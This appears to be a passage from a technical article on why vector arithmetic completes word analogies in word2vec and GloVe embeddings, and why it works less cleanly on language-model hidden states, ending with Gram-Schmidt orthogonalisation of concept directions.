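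The argument assumes that the ratios match, apart from noise, so it explains how the pattern survives compression but not why text contains it. The assumption that the vectors are evenly spread is also doubtful. Arora and colleagues found that some of its consequences roughly held in their own vectors, but *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2018) cites later experiments in which skip-gram vectors were not evenly spread.

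Ethayarajh and colleagues do without that assumption and ask when a parallelogram is exact. Opposite sides must have equal lengths and the four points must lie in one plane. If the vectors fit the statistics perfectly, and under some further assumptions about how word and context vectors correspond, the squared distance between two words x and y depends only on

PMI(x, y) + log p(x, y) = log [p(y | x) p(x | y)]

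and gets smaller as this quantity grows. The chance of finding *queen* near *king*, multiplied by the chance of finding *king* near *queen*, must therefore equal the same product for *man* and *woman*. The pairs *man*–*king* and *woman*–*queen* must match in the same way. These are demanding conditions for real text.

### The paraphrase account and its trouble with data

In *Analogies Explained*, Allen and Hospedales (2019) tried to connect the arithmetic to meaning. They say that *king* paraphrases the pair {*man*, *royal*} if the words near *king* have the same distribution as the words near *man* and *royal* when they occur together. The royal analogy has a pair on each side, so the text around *queen* and *man* together should resemble the text around *king* and *woman* together.

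For each context word c, they derive

PMI(queen, c) = PMI(king, c) − PMI(man, c) + PMI(woman, c) + ρ(c) + σ(c) − τ

The paraphrase error measures how far the two pairs are from being interchangeable:

ρ(c) = log [p(c | queen, man) / p(c | king, woman)]

The other two terms, τ and σ(c), measure dependence within the pairs. The term τ is zero if *king* and *woman* occur together more often than chance predicts and *queen* and *man* do so to the same degree. The term σ(c) is the same comparison restricted to text that contains c.

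The equation is an identity, so it holds for any four words, even if they don't form an analogy. The explanation depends on the further claim that for a real analogy ρ is small and the dependence terms nearly cancel. One advantage of this approach is that it doesn't require vectors to be evenly spread or a word's two vectors to be equal. Arora and colleagues assumed the two vectors were equal, which Allen and Hospedales show to be false for word2vec.

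*Paraphrases do not explain word analogies* (Fournier and Dunbar, 2021) tested the claim about ρ on 100 million characters of Wikipedia. The account relies on word pairs such as *king* and *woman*, but only 16% of the pairs needed for the BATS analogies ever occurred together within a five-word window, so the error terms are undefined for the rest. Word2vec trained on the same text with the same window still completed the analogies about as well as expected.

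For the pairs that did occur, Fournier and Dunbar ranked about a hundred million possible word pairs by how closely they paraphrased one side of each analogy. The pair on the other side should have ranked near the top, but its average rank was in the millions for nearly every relation. Its paraphrase error was smaller than the dependence terms, but millions of irrelevant pairs had even smaller errors.

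Allen and Hospedales assumed a text large enough for all the relevant words to occur together, but many of Fournier and Dunbar's estimates must be based on only a few occurrences. A bigger corpus might improve the ranks, but it wouldn't help the account explain these particular vectors, because word2vec learned them from the small corpus alone. Whatever made the analogies work was already in the counts of how often two words occurred together.

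### Words as bundles of attributes

Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, ask what kind of language would produce matching ratios. They reject the even spread because it would give the PMI table a block of identical eigenvalues, and the eigenvalues they computed from Wikipedia vary widely. They start from the idea in psychology that people characterise a word by a list of features.

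In their model a word is a list of d yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or not and female or not, which they write as +1 or −1. Each attribute affects a word's neighbours independently of the others. In the simplest version, two words that agree on attribute k occur together 1 + s times as often as they otherwise would, and two words that disagree 1 − s times as often. The strength s lies between 0 and 1 and differs between attributes. Multiplying these factors for all the attributes gives

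M(i, j) = P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j))

which is PMI before taking the logarithm. Changing a word's gender changes a single factor, whatever its other attributes are, so the ratios match exactly.

Korchinski and colleagues build word vectors from this table's eigenvectors. Each eigenvector has one number for each word in the vocabulary, and its eigenvalue indicates how much of the table it accounts for. Keeping the K eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues gives the best approximation of the table with K coordinates per word. Word2vec ends up close to this solution for a table that approximates PMI, according to earlier work summarised in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026).

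The smallest case has two attributes and four words. With a strength of 0.64 for royalty and 0.25 for gender, *king* and *queen* agree on royalty and differ on gender, so M = 1.64 × 0.75 = 1.23. *King* and *woman* differ on both, so M = 0.36 × 0.75 = 0.27. The full table has four patterns, here multiplied by the square roots of their eigenvalues and scaled so that the dot products of the word vectors reproduce M:

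| Pattern | Eigenvalue | *man* | *woman* | *king* | *queen* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Royalty | 2.56 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Gender | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Royalty × gender | 0.64 | 0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0.4 |

Each word's vector is its column. If we keep only the top two rows, *king* and *queen* have the same vector, (1, 0.8), and so do *man* and *woman*. The sum king − man + woman is then also (1, 0.8), which matches both *king* and *queen*. Adding the third row gives the words different vectors, and the sum becomes (1, 0.8, 0.5), which is exactly the vector for *queen*.

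Adding a fourth row breaks the analogy. The last coordinate of *king* − *man* + *woman* is −0.4 − 0.4 − 0.4 = −1.2, whereas *queen* has 0.4, and the word closest to the result is now *king*. The fourth pattern is a product of two attributes, so a word's value on it isn't a sum of a royalty part and a gender part.

Taking the logarithm of M removes the problem because it turns the product into a sum with one term per attribute. The product pattern disappears, and extra coordinates contribute nothing. In this version of the model, the parallelogram is exact whatever the strengths are, and the query returns *queen* even when the input words are not excluded.

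Korchinski and colleagues tried to explain four observations from earlier studies, and the example shows three of them. First, the top eigenvectors of M separate aspects of meaning, as the royalty and gender rows do. Second, analogies improve as the number of coordinates grows and then level off, because each new coordinate adds a weaker attribute until none remain. Third, analogies work better with log M than with M. In a table of 10,000 words from Wikipedia, log M again did better, and accuracy with log M levelled off at high dimensions instead of falling.

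### Removing every example of the relation

The fourth observation is that analogies survive when *king* and *queen* never appear together. Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos (2020), in *Understanding the Source of Semantic Regularities in Word Embeddings*, took a web corpus of about three billion words and, for each relation, deleted every sentence containing both words of a pair. A harsher version deleted every sentence containing any two words from the relation's whole list, so *king* could no longer appear with *woman* or *brother* either. They then trained new word2vec vectors and ran the ordinary query, with the input words excluded:

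| Relation, Google set | Full text | Pairs removed | Any two listed words removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family (*king–queen*) | 91.1% | 85.0% | 69.8% |
| Nationality adjective | 86.4% | 80.2% | 81.3% |
| Common capitals | 61.7% | 53.0% | 51.4% |
| World capitals | 49.4% | 31.3% | 30.1% |
| City to state | 14.1% | 7.7% | 8.6% |
| Currency | 8.7% | 5.1% | 5.8% |
| Average | 51.9% | 43.7% | 41.2% |

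Deleting sentences also makes the words rarer. To check whether this caused the drop, Chiang and colleagues replaced each deleted sentence with two new ones, each containing one of the two words. The average changed only slightly, from 43.7% to 43.9%.

The losses are probably modest because *queen* differs from *king* mostly in how often each occurs near *she*, *he* and *dress*, as in the invented table of neighbours. Deleting the sentences that mention both monarchs hardly changes those counts. Korchinski and colleagues make this precise. With eight attributes there are 256 words, and removing the male–female pairs alters only one of the 256 entries in each row, while the gender pattern depends on the whole row. As the number of attributes grows, the change becomes negligible relative to the eigenvalues. Resetting the corresponding entries in the Wikipedia table also reduced accuracy only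 slightly.

Direct mentions still help. Accuracy on world capitals fell by more than a third, perhaps because sentences such as "Lisbon is the capital of Portugal" are a main source of information about less famous places. Because the input words are excluded as answers, part of each score reflects closeness between words, so the experiment is less direct evidence about parallel differences than it looks from the percentages.

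Analogies in the attribute model can also withstand missing words and noise. In a simulation with twelve attributes, Korchinski and colleagues kept only 15% of the possible words, which discards over 97% of the table, and added noise to the rest. Analogies still worked well once the embeddings had as many coordinates as there were attributes. Too many coordinates eventually made the results worse, because the extra coordinates mostly record noise.

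This seems the most convincing explanation, since it accounts for both the matching ratios and the removal experiment with one assumption. But the assumption is strong. Nobody has listed the attributes for a real vocabulary, and they can't all act independently. Korchinski and colleagues mention words with several senses, such as *bank*, and attributes that form hierarchies. The exact parallelograms in their model are an idealisation, and the model doesn't predict angles as wide as the 73 degrees typical of plurals and verb endings in word2vec.

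(There is also a purely geometric route to the parallelogram. *Exact semantic readout from compressed vector representations* (2026) proves that the most compact exact representation of four entities with two yes-or-no features has to be one. It nonetheless attributes the parallelograms in trained embeddings to co-occurrence, because trained embeddings are not exact.)

### A constant difference or a rotation

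Karkada and colleagues extend the theory from yes-or-no attributes to continuous ones, such as the time of year. How often two months occur together depends mainly on how far apart they are in the calendar, and they prove that this arranges the month vectors in a closed loop. The loop still appears when every sentence that mentions two months is deleted, at least with a moderate number of coordinates.

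On a circle, the step from January to February is the exact opposite of the step from July to August. The twelve steps average to zero, so there is no concept direction for "next month", even though the relation is perfectly regular, with each month a 30-degree rotation from the one before.

Ethayarajh (2019), in *Rotate King to get Queen*, tried rotations on ordinary relations. For each relation in the Google set, the method first averages the difference vectors to get a constant shift b. It then takes 2,000 random words, adds b to each, and finds the orthogonal matrix that comes closest to reproducing the shifted positions. An orthogonal matrix rotates the space, possibly with a reflection, and leaves lengths and angles unchanged. Ethayarajh also fitted an unrestricted linear map in the same way. These are some of the accuracies with GloVe vectors:

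| Relation | Constant difference | Rotation | Any linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 91.3% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Common capitals | 95.7% | 95.7% | 95.7% |
| Third-person verbs | 80.0% | 90.0% | 73.3% |
| City to state | 92.6% | 52.9% | 89.7% |
| Currency | 26.7% | 30.0% | 46.7% |
| Average over 14 relations | 78.2% | 76.1% | 79.8% |

On average the rotation does almost as well as the constant difference, but it fails badly on cities and states. All three columns overstate how well the methods work, because b comes from the same word pairs that the test uses.

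The result is weaker evidence for rotations than it looks, since Ethayarajh fitted each rotation to imitate the constant shift. The linear map is closer still to the original. Working through the least-squares formula shows that it sends a word x to

x + (g · x) b

for some fixed vector g. It moves every word along the same direction b and changes only how far each one goes. Its slightly higher average suggests that one step length doesn't suit every word, but it gives no reason to abandon the direction.

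A rotation would explain why the differences between paired words are not exactly parallel. If we rotate two word vectors in a plane through the same angle, they move in directions that differ by the angle between the vectors. *King* would then move towards *queen* in a different direction from *man* towards *woman*, and the average difference would match neither. On family words, a rotation and a fixed difference both score 91.3% on the analogy test, so we can't use that test to decide which description is right.

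The difference woman − man, or an average of such differences, is therefore more safely called *a* gender direction than *the* gender direction, because it summarises how particular word pairs differ in a particular set of embeddings. Adding it to a new word's vector assumes that the word's female counterpart lies in the same direction from it.

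## Why the arithmetic is less clean inside language models

The arithmetic works much worse on the hidden states of ordinary language models than on the fixed vectors of word2vec and GloVe. In the BATS comparison by Mahajan and colleagues, only the purpose-built embedding models ada-002 and Gecko beat the older methods on the ordinary query.

Mahajan and colleagues also tried a plain search, which ignores the difference vector and returns the nearest neighbour of one input word. These are the averages over the four types of relation:

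| Model | Ordinary query | Plain search |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 35% | 16% |
| word2vec | 32% | 18% |
| LLaMA 2 | 14% | 8% |
| LLaMA 3 | 5% | 6% |
| Mistral | 5% | 6% |
| OLMo | 5% | 7% |

For the last three models, the arithmetic did slightly worse than leaving it out. The embedding models don't have a general advantage over the older methods either, as the results by type of relation show:

| Model | Inflectional | Derivational | Encyclopedic | Lexicographic |
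|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 72.0% | 35.1% | 26.2% | 6.0% |
| ada-002 | 76.1% | 67.7% | 11.5% | 9.7% |
| LLaMA 2 | 23.0% | 27.1% | 5.5% | 2.3% |

Most of ada-002's lead came from derivational relations, such as *create–recreate*. On encyclopedic relations, such as countries and capitals, it got less than half GloVe's score.

The test puts ordinary language models at a disadvantage because it uses their last hidden states for isolated words, averaged over tokens where necessary. The low scores therefore apply to one way of extracting a word vector from a language model, and it may be a poor one. Mahajan and colleagues do not establish the causes. Other experiments suggest five, but none measures how much of the gap each explains.

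### The last hidden state predicts the next token

A language model uses its last hidden state to score possible next tokens, so training shapes that state to predict what comes next. After *king* on its own, the next token might be *of*, a comma or the start of a verb.

Skip-gram and language models both learn by predicting words, so the difference probably comes from which words they predict. Skip-gram predicts all the words within a few places on either side, where *she*, *he* and *dress* appear at different rates near *queen* and *king*. A language model predicts the next token, which carries less information about gender and more about grammar and punctuation.

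Research on other language models fits this account. *LMMS Reloaded* (2021) reviews several studies in which the top layers hurt performance on word-similarity tasks, while averaging over several layers improved it. The high scores of ada-002 and Gecko also suggest that a different training goal can help, though it doesn't always. Of two models trained to produce sentence embeddings, SBERT scored 24% on the ordinary query and SimCSE scored 2.5%, about the same as OpenELM.

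### Words in pieces

Averaging over a word's tokens also causes trouble. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of *waxwing*, a bird whose name Llama-2-7b splits into *w*, *ax* and *wing*. The model reads from left to right, so its hidden state at *w* can't yet contain anything about birds. Averaging over the three positions mixes that state with the one at *wing*, where the model has read the whole word.

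Feucht and colleagues found evidence that when a word is split into several tokens, models rely on the last one. Each attention layer consists of several heads, which copy information from earlier positions in different ways. The heads that copy whole words mostly attend to a word's last token, where other studies had also located its meaning. Using the hidden state at that token therefore looks better than averaging the hidden states of all the word's tokens.

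The averaging may even favour some relations. *Create* and *recreate* can share a token, so adding *re-* is then partly an operation on the tokens themselves. That might be why LLaMA 2 did better on derivational than on inflectional relations, the reverse of GloVe and word2vec. This is a guess, because Mahajan and colleagues give results by type of relation and not by number of tokens.

### The same word in different contexts

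A language model has no single hidden state for *king* to put into the formula, because a word's vector changes with the sentence around it. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) measured this change in three early language models, ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. In all three, the average cosine similarity between a word's vectors in different sentences, adjusted for how similar random words are, fell towards the upper layers. In GPT-2's last layer, a word's vectors in two different sentences were hardly more alike than the vectors of two random words.

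The variety of contexts a word appears in seems to matter more than its number of meanings, because words such as *the*, *of* and *to* varied most despite having few senses. After a similar adjustment, one fixed direction per word accounted for less than 5% of the variance in that word's hidden states, on average, in every layer of every model tested.

Entering a word on its own doesn't avoid the problem, because an empty context is also a context, and an unusual one. Mahajan and colleagues had a language model write sentences around 1,200 words and measured the angles between last hidden states of the same word:

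| Comparison | LLaMA 2 | LLaMA 3 | Mistral | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two sentences that differ by one synonym | 15° | 15° | 15° | 17° |
| A sentence and its paraphrases | 41° | 39° | 37° | 43° |
| Sentences that use different senses of the word | 60° | 56° | 59° | 64° |
| The word alone and the word in the paraphrases | 73° | 65° | 57° | 56° |

The vector for a word in isolation is a poor substitute for the word's typical vector. It is about as far from the vectors for the word's ordinary uses as those for two different senses are from each other, and further in the two LLaMA models.

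*ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) gives an example of how far the preceding text can pull a vector from a word's meaning. Liu and Han ran GPT-2 Small on a paragraph that mentions a bank with counters and vaults, then a bank of earth by a river. The rest of the sentence makes clear that the second *bank* is a riverbank, but at that word the model had processed only as far as "then a bank". Near the top of the network, the strongest components of the hidden state at that word still included some that Liu and Han had labelled as investment.

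Combining a word's hidden states from many sentences can undo some of this variation. Ethayarajh made a fixed vector for each word from the first principal component of those states. These vectors did better than GloVe on many standard tests of word vectors, which suggests that hidden states contain good information about words, but that it is hard to see in any single occurrence.

### Vectors that crowd together

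Hidden states also crowd into a narrow part of the space, a property called anisotropy. If vectors pointed in all directions equally, the average cosine between two random words would be about 0. Ethayarajh found averages of about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 of GPT-2 and almost 1 in the last layer. *Low Anisotropy Sense Retrofitting (LASeR)* (2021) reports much stronger crowding in GPT-2 and XLNet than in BERT and ELECTRA, which use the text on both sides of a word. Mahajan and colleagues found high cosines between random words for OpenELM, the LLaMA models and ada-002.

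The crowding makes raw cosines hard to interpret. Ethayarajh points out that if random words have an average cosine of 0.99, a cosine of 0.95 between two occurrences of the same word means they are less similar than random words typically are.

It is less clear that crowding spoils the arithmetic. Suppose that every word's vector is x = m + vₓ, where m is the same for all words and vₓ is specific to the word. Then

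king − man + woman = m + (v_king − v_man + v_woman)

so the shared part cancels in the difference and appears once in the sum, as it does in every candidate word. If m has length 3 and the specific parts have length 1 and are perpendicular to m and to one another, two unrelated words have a cosine of 9/10. When m is long, the cosine between any two vectors x and y is roughly

1 − |vₓ − v_y|² / (2|m|²)

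A shared offset squeezes all the cosine scores together near 1, but they still rank candidates by the distance between their specific parts, so the offset needn't change the answer much. The results for ada-002 support this, since it has high cosines between random words but also the best score on the ordinary query.

A few coordinates with very large and variable values would do more damage than a shared offset, because the differences they create don't cancel. Liu and Han mention earlier work that found such outliers in the hidden states of language models. If one coordinate differs by 10 between two words for reasons unrelated to meaning, while the step from male to female has length 1, the cosine will mostly reflect that coordinate.

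### Spelling, grammar and meaning in one vector

A model that writes text has to represent more than the meaning of each word. For *boat*, it also has to represent that the word is a singular noun and begins with *b*, and it may need to represent that the word rhymes with *coat*. Some of these properties are already mixed together in the token embeddings, before context has any effect.

Liu and Han applied independent component analysis to the embedding table of Qwen 3.5 2B, which has 248,320 tokens. This method looks for directions along which the tokens' values depart as far as possible from a bell curve. Typically, a few tokens have large values along such a direction and the rest have values near zero. People then examined the tokens with the highest values along each direction and gave the direction a working label.

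*King* and *queen* share a component labelled "Royal", as we would expect from the parallelogram. But *queen* also has strong components for "Woman, Female" and for the letter Q, while *king* has one for the letter K, along with others for word form and common tokens. If *man* and *woman* have letter components too, king − man + woman contains the royal and female parts, plus a K, minus an M, plus a W, but not the Q in *queen*.

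The pairs aren't symmetrical either. "Woman, Female" is among the five strongest components of *queen* and *actress*, but *king* and *actor* have no male counterpart in their top five, though *father* does. So the step from male to female adds a female component in some pairs and may also remove a male one in others, which would make the differences only partly parallel.

This evidence concerns token embeddings, and Liu and Han didn't measure the accuracy of analogies in them. Earlier measurements on GPT-2 by Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar are consistent with it: for inflections, the differences between GPT-2's token embeddings were less parallel than those in word2vec. Neither result necessarily holds for hidden states, because even for the same concept, the difference between two token vectors can point in a different direction from the difference between two hidden states.

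### Filtering hidden states for meaning or spelling

If the clutter is the problem, removing it should improve the arithmetic. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) tested this on hidden states from Llama-2-7b in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*. To remove the clutter, they used a filter based on the attention heads that the model uses for copying.

*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* describes how to find those heads. The first prompt is a string of random tokens followed by a word such as *waxwing*. The random string then repeats, and the prompt stops after the *w*, so a model that copies correctly continues with *ax*. In a second prompt, other random tokens replace everything before the repetition, which leaves nothing to copy. Feucht and colleagues take one head's output from the first run, at the position just before the final *w*, and insert it at the same position in the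 second run. If the probability of *ax* rises one step later, the head probably carried the whole word, because a head that copied only the next token would have carried *w*.

They ran the same test with random tokens in place of a word, measured the effect on the very next token, and found a largely separate set of heads that copy single tokens. Disabling the heads that copy whole words damaged performance on translation, synonyms and antonyms but left literal copying intact. Disabling the token-copying heads destroyed the ability to copy nonsense. With 32 token-copying heads disabled, Llama-2-7b paraphrased a sentence that the prompt would normally lead it to repeat. The split was less clear in Pythia-6.9b, another model they tested.

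Each head h has two matrices. Vₕ extracts a short list of numbers from a hidden state, and Oₕ turns that list into a vector that the head can add elsewhere. The product OₕVₕ therefore determines which information the head copies. Feucht, Wallace and Bau added up these products for the 80 heads that scored highest for copying whole words:

L = Σₕ OₕVₕ

Multiplying a hidden state by L gives a filtered version of that state. L adds together the 80 heads, which come from different layers, so it doesn't correspond to any single step in the model, but adding heads across layers had worked in earlier research.

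For the capitals test, they put "She travelled to" before each country and city and took the hidden state at the word's last token. They then computed

L(Athens − Greece + China)

and checked whether the closest filtered vector was the one for *Beijing*. With unfiltered hidden states, the right answer was closest 47% of the time. With the filter, it was closest 80% of the time. A filter made from all the model's heads did less well, as did one made from the heads that copy tokens, so the gain depends on which heads go into the sum.

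The filter for copying tokens works best where the spelling changes, as in coding − code + dance = *dancing*. On the project's website, Feucht, Wallace and Bau give figures for this relation of about 30% without a filter and 80% with it. Plural nouns work with either filter, perhaps because the plural changes both the meaning and the spelling. Verb endings such as *search–searches* work only with the token filter. Adverbs, comparatives and superlatives are exceptions, since neither filter beat the sum of all heads for them.

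The arithmetic fails on opposites for a simpler reason. If adding one vector o turned any word into its opposite, then possible + o = impossible and impossible + o = possible. Adding the two equations gives 2o = 0, so o must be zero, which would leave every word unchanged.

The filter made from 80 heads stretches some directions and shrinks others, but it discards none outright, because together the matrices cover all 4,096 dimensions of the hidden state. Feucht and colleagues then kept only the 256 directions that each filter stretches most and set the rest to zero. Accuracy held up, so the information these analogies need fits into about a sixteenth of the dimensions.

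Feucht and colleagues chose the heads, and the number 80, using a copying test that had nothing to do with analogies. This makes the result more convincing than if they had fitted the filter to countries and capitals, because almost any relation looks more regular in a subspace fitted to its own examples. They did choose the best layer for each task by looking at the scores, which probably inflates all the figures a little.

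The prefixes also matter. Feucht and colleagues used "You will have to pay in" for currencies and "Here is a random word in English:" for most grammatical relations. Without a prefix, accuracy on currencies fell sharply, perhaps because there was no context to show that *real* meant Brazilian money. Common capitals and nationality adjectives did slightly better without one, so a word with only one likely meaning may not need that context.

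It would be tempting to set the 80% beside the 5% for LLaMA 3, but the two tests are too different:

| | Mahajan and colleagues | Feucht and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Possible answers | About 80,000 words | Only the words in the task |
| Input words | Excluded | Allowed, and often returned by mistake |
| Layer | Last | Best for each task |
| Context | None | Usually a short prefix |
| Split words | Average over tokens | Last token |

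The capitals task has at most a few hundred words, which makes the search far easier. Allowing the input words as answers makes it harder. The fair comparison is between 47% and 80%, because both come from the same model, words and search. Llama-2-7b's hidden states contain a fairly regular step from country to capital, but other information hides part of it.

### Sentences that differ by one word

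Arithmetic can also work in the last layer if the comparison changes only one thing. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) uses sentences built from one template. A typical analogy starts with "the actor will see the chef", subtracts "the actor will help the pilot", adds "the judge will help the pilot", and should give "the judge will see the chef".

For three language models (Qwen3-8B, OLMo-2-13B and GPT-OSS-20B), the experiment used the last hidden state at the full stop, after the model had processed the whole sentence. The search covered all 29,645 sentences the template allows, including the input sentences.

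Their explanation is that the hidden state is approximately a sum of bindings between words, which they call fillers, and roles:

h ≈ W(actor ⊗ subject + see ⊗ verb + chef ⊗ object) + b

Here W is a matrix and b a constant vector. The symbol ⊗ multiplies every number in the word's vector by every number in the role's vector. *Actor* as a subject therefore has a different effect from *actor* as an object, which a plain sum of word vectors couldn't achieve. When two sentences differ only in their subject, the verb, the object and b all cancel:

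h(judge sentence) − h(actor sentence) ≈ W((judge − actor) ⊗ subject)

The right-hand side doesn't depend on the verb or object, so the same step should appear in every such pair of sentences. Zhang and McCoy fitted this formula to the hidden states and tested it on new sentences. It accounted for 64% to 74% of the variance in the three language models and at least 90% in three embedding models. Steps computed from the fitted formula completed the analogies at least as accurately as steps taken from the models' own vectors.

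For ModernBERT, one of the embedding models, the differences between matching sentence pairs had an average cosine of 0.89, or an angle of about 27 degrees. This is well under the 60-degree limit for a query to succeed when the input words are allowed as answers.

But this is an easier problem than the royal analogy. Both sentence pairs replace the same word, *actor*, with the same word, *judge*. The pairs *man–woman* and *king–queen* share a relation but no words, so their differences match only if the model represents gender in the same way for commoners and monarchs. The template also fixes the number of words and their order. The experiment shows that a language model can combine the parts of a sentence almost additively, and that vector arithmetic is still possible at the last layer. It doesn't test whether the words themselves form parallelograms.

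### Asking the model for the answer

A language model can also complete analogies by answering a prompt. When Feucht and colleagues gave Llama-2-7b five examples of countries and capitals and asked for another capital, it was right about 80% of the time, which is about as good as the filtered arithmetic. Arithmetic on the model's raw hidden states gave the right capital 47% of the time.

More recent models handle looser relations too. In the study by Liu and colleagues, human judges rated 217 of the completions produced only by models above the best human answer. For "diary is to person as crown is to ...", the models' answer *monarch* scored 4.0 out of 7, while the best human answer, *king*, scored 3.5. A failed vector query is therefore not evidence that a model can't handle the relation.

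A language model can still use vector addition internally to answer a question. In *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) followed GPT-2 Medium as it answered questions such as "What is the capital of Poland?" after one example. At each of its 24 layers, they applied the unembedding matrix early to find the token the model would have output if it had stopped there. The top token was *Poland* for several layers, then switched to *Warsaw* at layer 19, after that layer's MLP added a vector.

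Merullo and colleagues saved that vector and tried it elsewhere. They used prompts such as "table mug free China table mug free China table mug free", which lead the model to predict *China* but contain no hint of capitals. They then replaced the output of the MLPs in the last six layers with the saved vector. In their example, *Beijing* rose to the top. Vectors saved from other prompts did the same for capital letters and past tenses:

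| Task | Right answer in first place | Intervention had no real effect |
|---|---|---|
| World capitals | 21.3% | 37% |
| Capital letters | 53.5% | 4% |
| Past tense | 7.8% | 19% |

These success rates are low, but each vector came from a single prompt, and the right answer usually moved up the ranking even when it didn't reach first place. For world capitals, its average rank improved from about tenth to third. Some failures occurred because the model had little information about the country (for Armenia it predicted *Vienna*), and others because of the way it splits words. The method also worked less well for capitals and past tenses in GPT-J, a larger model.

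Unlike in the king query, the added vector here is the output of one of the model's own components rather than a difference between two words. It is also added to the hidden state from which the model is about to predict *China*, which differs from the hidden state at the word *China*. The model uses this step only when it has to recall the answer. When the prompt already stated that the capital of Poland is Warsaw, *Warsaw* appeared at layer 16 and *Poland* never came first. Merullo and colleagues also found the mechanism only for one-to-one relations, such as a country and its capital or a verb and its past tense.

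Feucht, Wallace and Bau suspect that the MLPs add the same vectors that their filter recovers from Athens − Greece, which would connect the two findings. They call this speculation, and the two findings come from experiments on different models.

Lee and Vijayan (2026), in *Functional Subspace, Where Language Models Can Use Vector Algebra to Solve Problems*, looked for addition in six larger models. Their prompts gave five solved examples, such as countries with their capitals, and then a new question. For each layer, they took the hidden states at the question word (q), the separator after it (s) and the answer (a), and measured their positions along 30 principal components. They then tested, one component at a time, how well

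a = αq + βs + γ

holds for fitted numbers α, β and γ. Along the best three components, the equation explained between 65% and 99% of the variance, depending on the model and task, and the fit was generally better in later layers. It explained almost nothing after they shuffled the answers.

But shuffling also separates each answer from its place in the prompt. If a component varies with position in the prompt, then q, s and a from the same example will agree along it whatever the words mean. A second control, which replaced the answers with punctuation and labels from anywhere in the same prompt, has the same weakness.

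Lee and Vijayan's intervention is better evidence that the components matter. Changing the last separator along the three best components altered the model's answer in at least 70% of trials for eleven of twelve combinations of model and task. Changing it along the three worst did so in at most 25%. This doesn't establish that the components represent the relation, since disrupting almost anything the answer depends on would also change it.

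A model may also represent the relation separately from the words. In *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025) looked for attention heads in Llama 3.1 whose output depends on the relation in the prompt and not on its format. Adding the outputs of the best three heads gave a vector for "antonym" that stayed similar when the examples were in French instead of English or the questions were multiple choice. They found a similar vector for "category", as in *table–furniture*. Sometimes the vector matched the correct relation but the model still gave a wrong answer, so identifying a relation and finding the word that completes it are partly separate steps.

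They found no such vector for "previous" or "next". The outputs grouped by format or by familiar lists, such as the alphabet and the days of the week, instead of by relation. The parallelogram method would fit months poorly anyway, because their static vectors can form a circle.

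## Making directions perpendicular with Gram-Schmidt, and where it breaks

Concept directions usually overlap. If the gender direction g and the royalty direction r have a cosine of 0.8, a word that lies exactly along g scores 0.8 on royalty, even if it has nothing to do with royalty. In steering, every unit of g added to a hidden state also raises its royalty score by 0.8. Researchers therefore often make the directions perpendicular, hoping that each score will then measure only one concept.

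Rotating the whole space can't make the directions perpendicular, because a rotation preserves all angles, as *ConceptBasis* (2026) notes. We have to change at least one of the directions, which changes what that direction measures.

### The algorithm, in both orders

Gram-Schmidt takes the directions v₁, v₂, v₃, … one at a time. It keeps the first, apart from dividing it by its length:

e₁ = v₁ / |v₁|

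From each later direction it subtracts the projections onto all the results so far, then rescales the remainder to length 1:

uⱼ = vⱼ − (vⱼ · e₁)e₁ − … − (vⱼ · eⱼ₋₁)eⱼ₋₁

eⱼ = uⱼ / |uⱼ|

If a direction is an exact combination of the earlier ones, its remainder is zero and there is nothing to rescale. (The dot products here are the ordinary ones, and another way of measuring angles would give different results.)

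Take g = (1, 0) and r = (0.8, 0.6). If gender goes first, it stays at (1, 0). The royalty remainder is

r − 0.8g = (0.8, 0.6) − (0.8, 0) = (0, 0.6)

which rescales to (0, 1). If royalty goes first, it stays at (0.8, 0.6), and the gender remainder is

g − 0.8r = (1, 0) − (0.64, 0.48) = (0.36, −0.48)

which rescales to (0.6, −0.8). In both orders, the direction that goes first keeps its meaning, and the other ends up 53 degrees away from where it started. The vector (0, 1) stands for whatever royalty contains beyond its overlap with gender, and calling it "royalty" can mislead.

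The procedure gives all of the shared part to whichever direction goes first, and we can't tell from the geometry which concept it belongs to. It also stops only one concept from leaking into the other's score. With gender first, a word along g scores 0 on the new royalty direction, but a word along the original r still scores 0.8 on gender. That 0.8 is a leak only if we think the original r, rather than the remainder, is the real royalty direction.

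In *Symmetric orthogonalization and probabilistic weights in resource quantification* (2025), a paper on quantum states, Torun calls this dependence on order arguably the method's most critical drawback. *Gram-Schmidt correlation bookkeeping for weighted FBET-type frameworks* (2026), which concerns correlated measurements, recommends declaring the order as a convention and checking that the results hold when the order is swapped. A researcher who wants a formality direction free of sentiment has a good reason to put sentiment first. Without such a reason, the order is another setting a researcher can adjust until the results look right.

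### Overlap from a shared word

Some overlaps have nothing to do with the concepts. The obvious single-pair directions are king − man for royalty and woman − man for gender, and both subtract *man*. Suppose that the three words are completely unrelated, with perpendicular vectors of length 1. Then

(king − man) · (woman − man) = king · woman − king · man − man · woman + man · man = 0 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 1

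Each difference has length √2, so their cosine is 1/2. All of it comes from the term man · man.

If we now orthogonalise with royalty first, the gender direction becomes

woman − man − ½(king − man) = woman − ½ man − ½ king

This contrasts *woman* with the average of *man* and *king*, so it is no longer a gender contrast. The subtraction was meant to separate royalty from gender, but it has introduced a connection between them. Before the subtraction, *king* had a dot product of 0 with the gender difference, as an unrelated word should. Afterwards it has −½, the same as *man*.

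This also happens when the words are related, as long as every pair has the same cosine s. The dot product of the two differences is then 1 − s and each difference has a squared length of 2(1 − s), so the cosine between them is still 1/2. The three words form an equilateral triangle, and the angle between the differences is its 60-degree angle at *man*.

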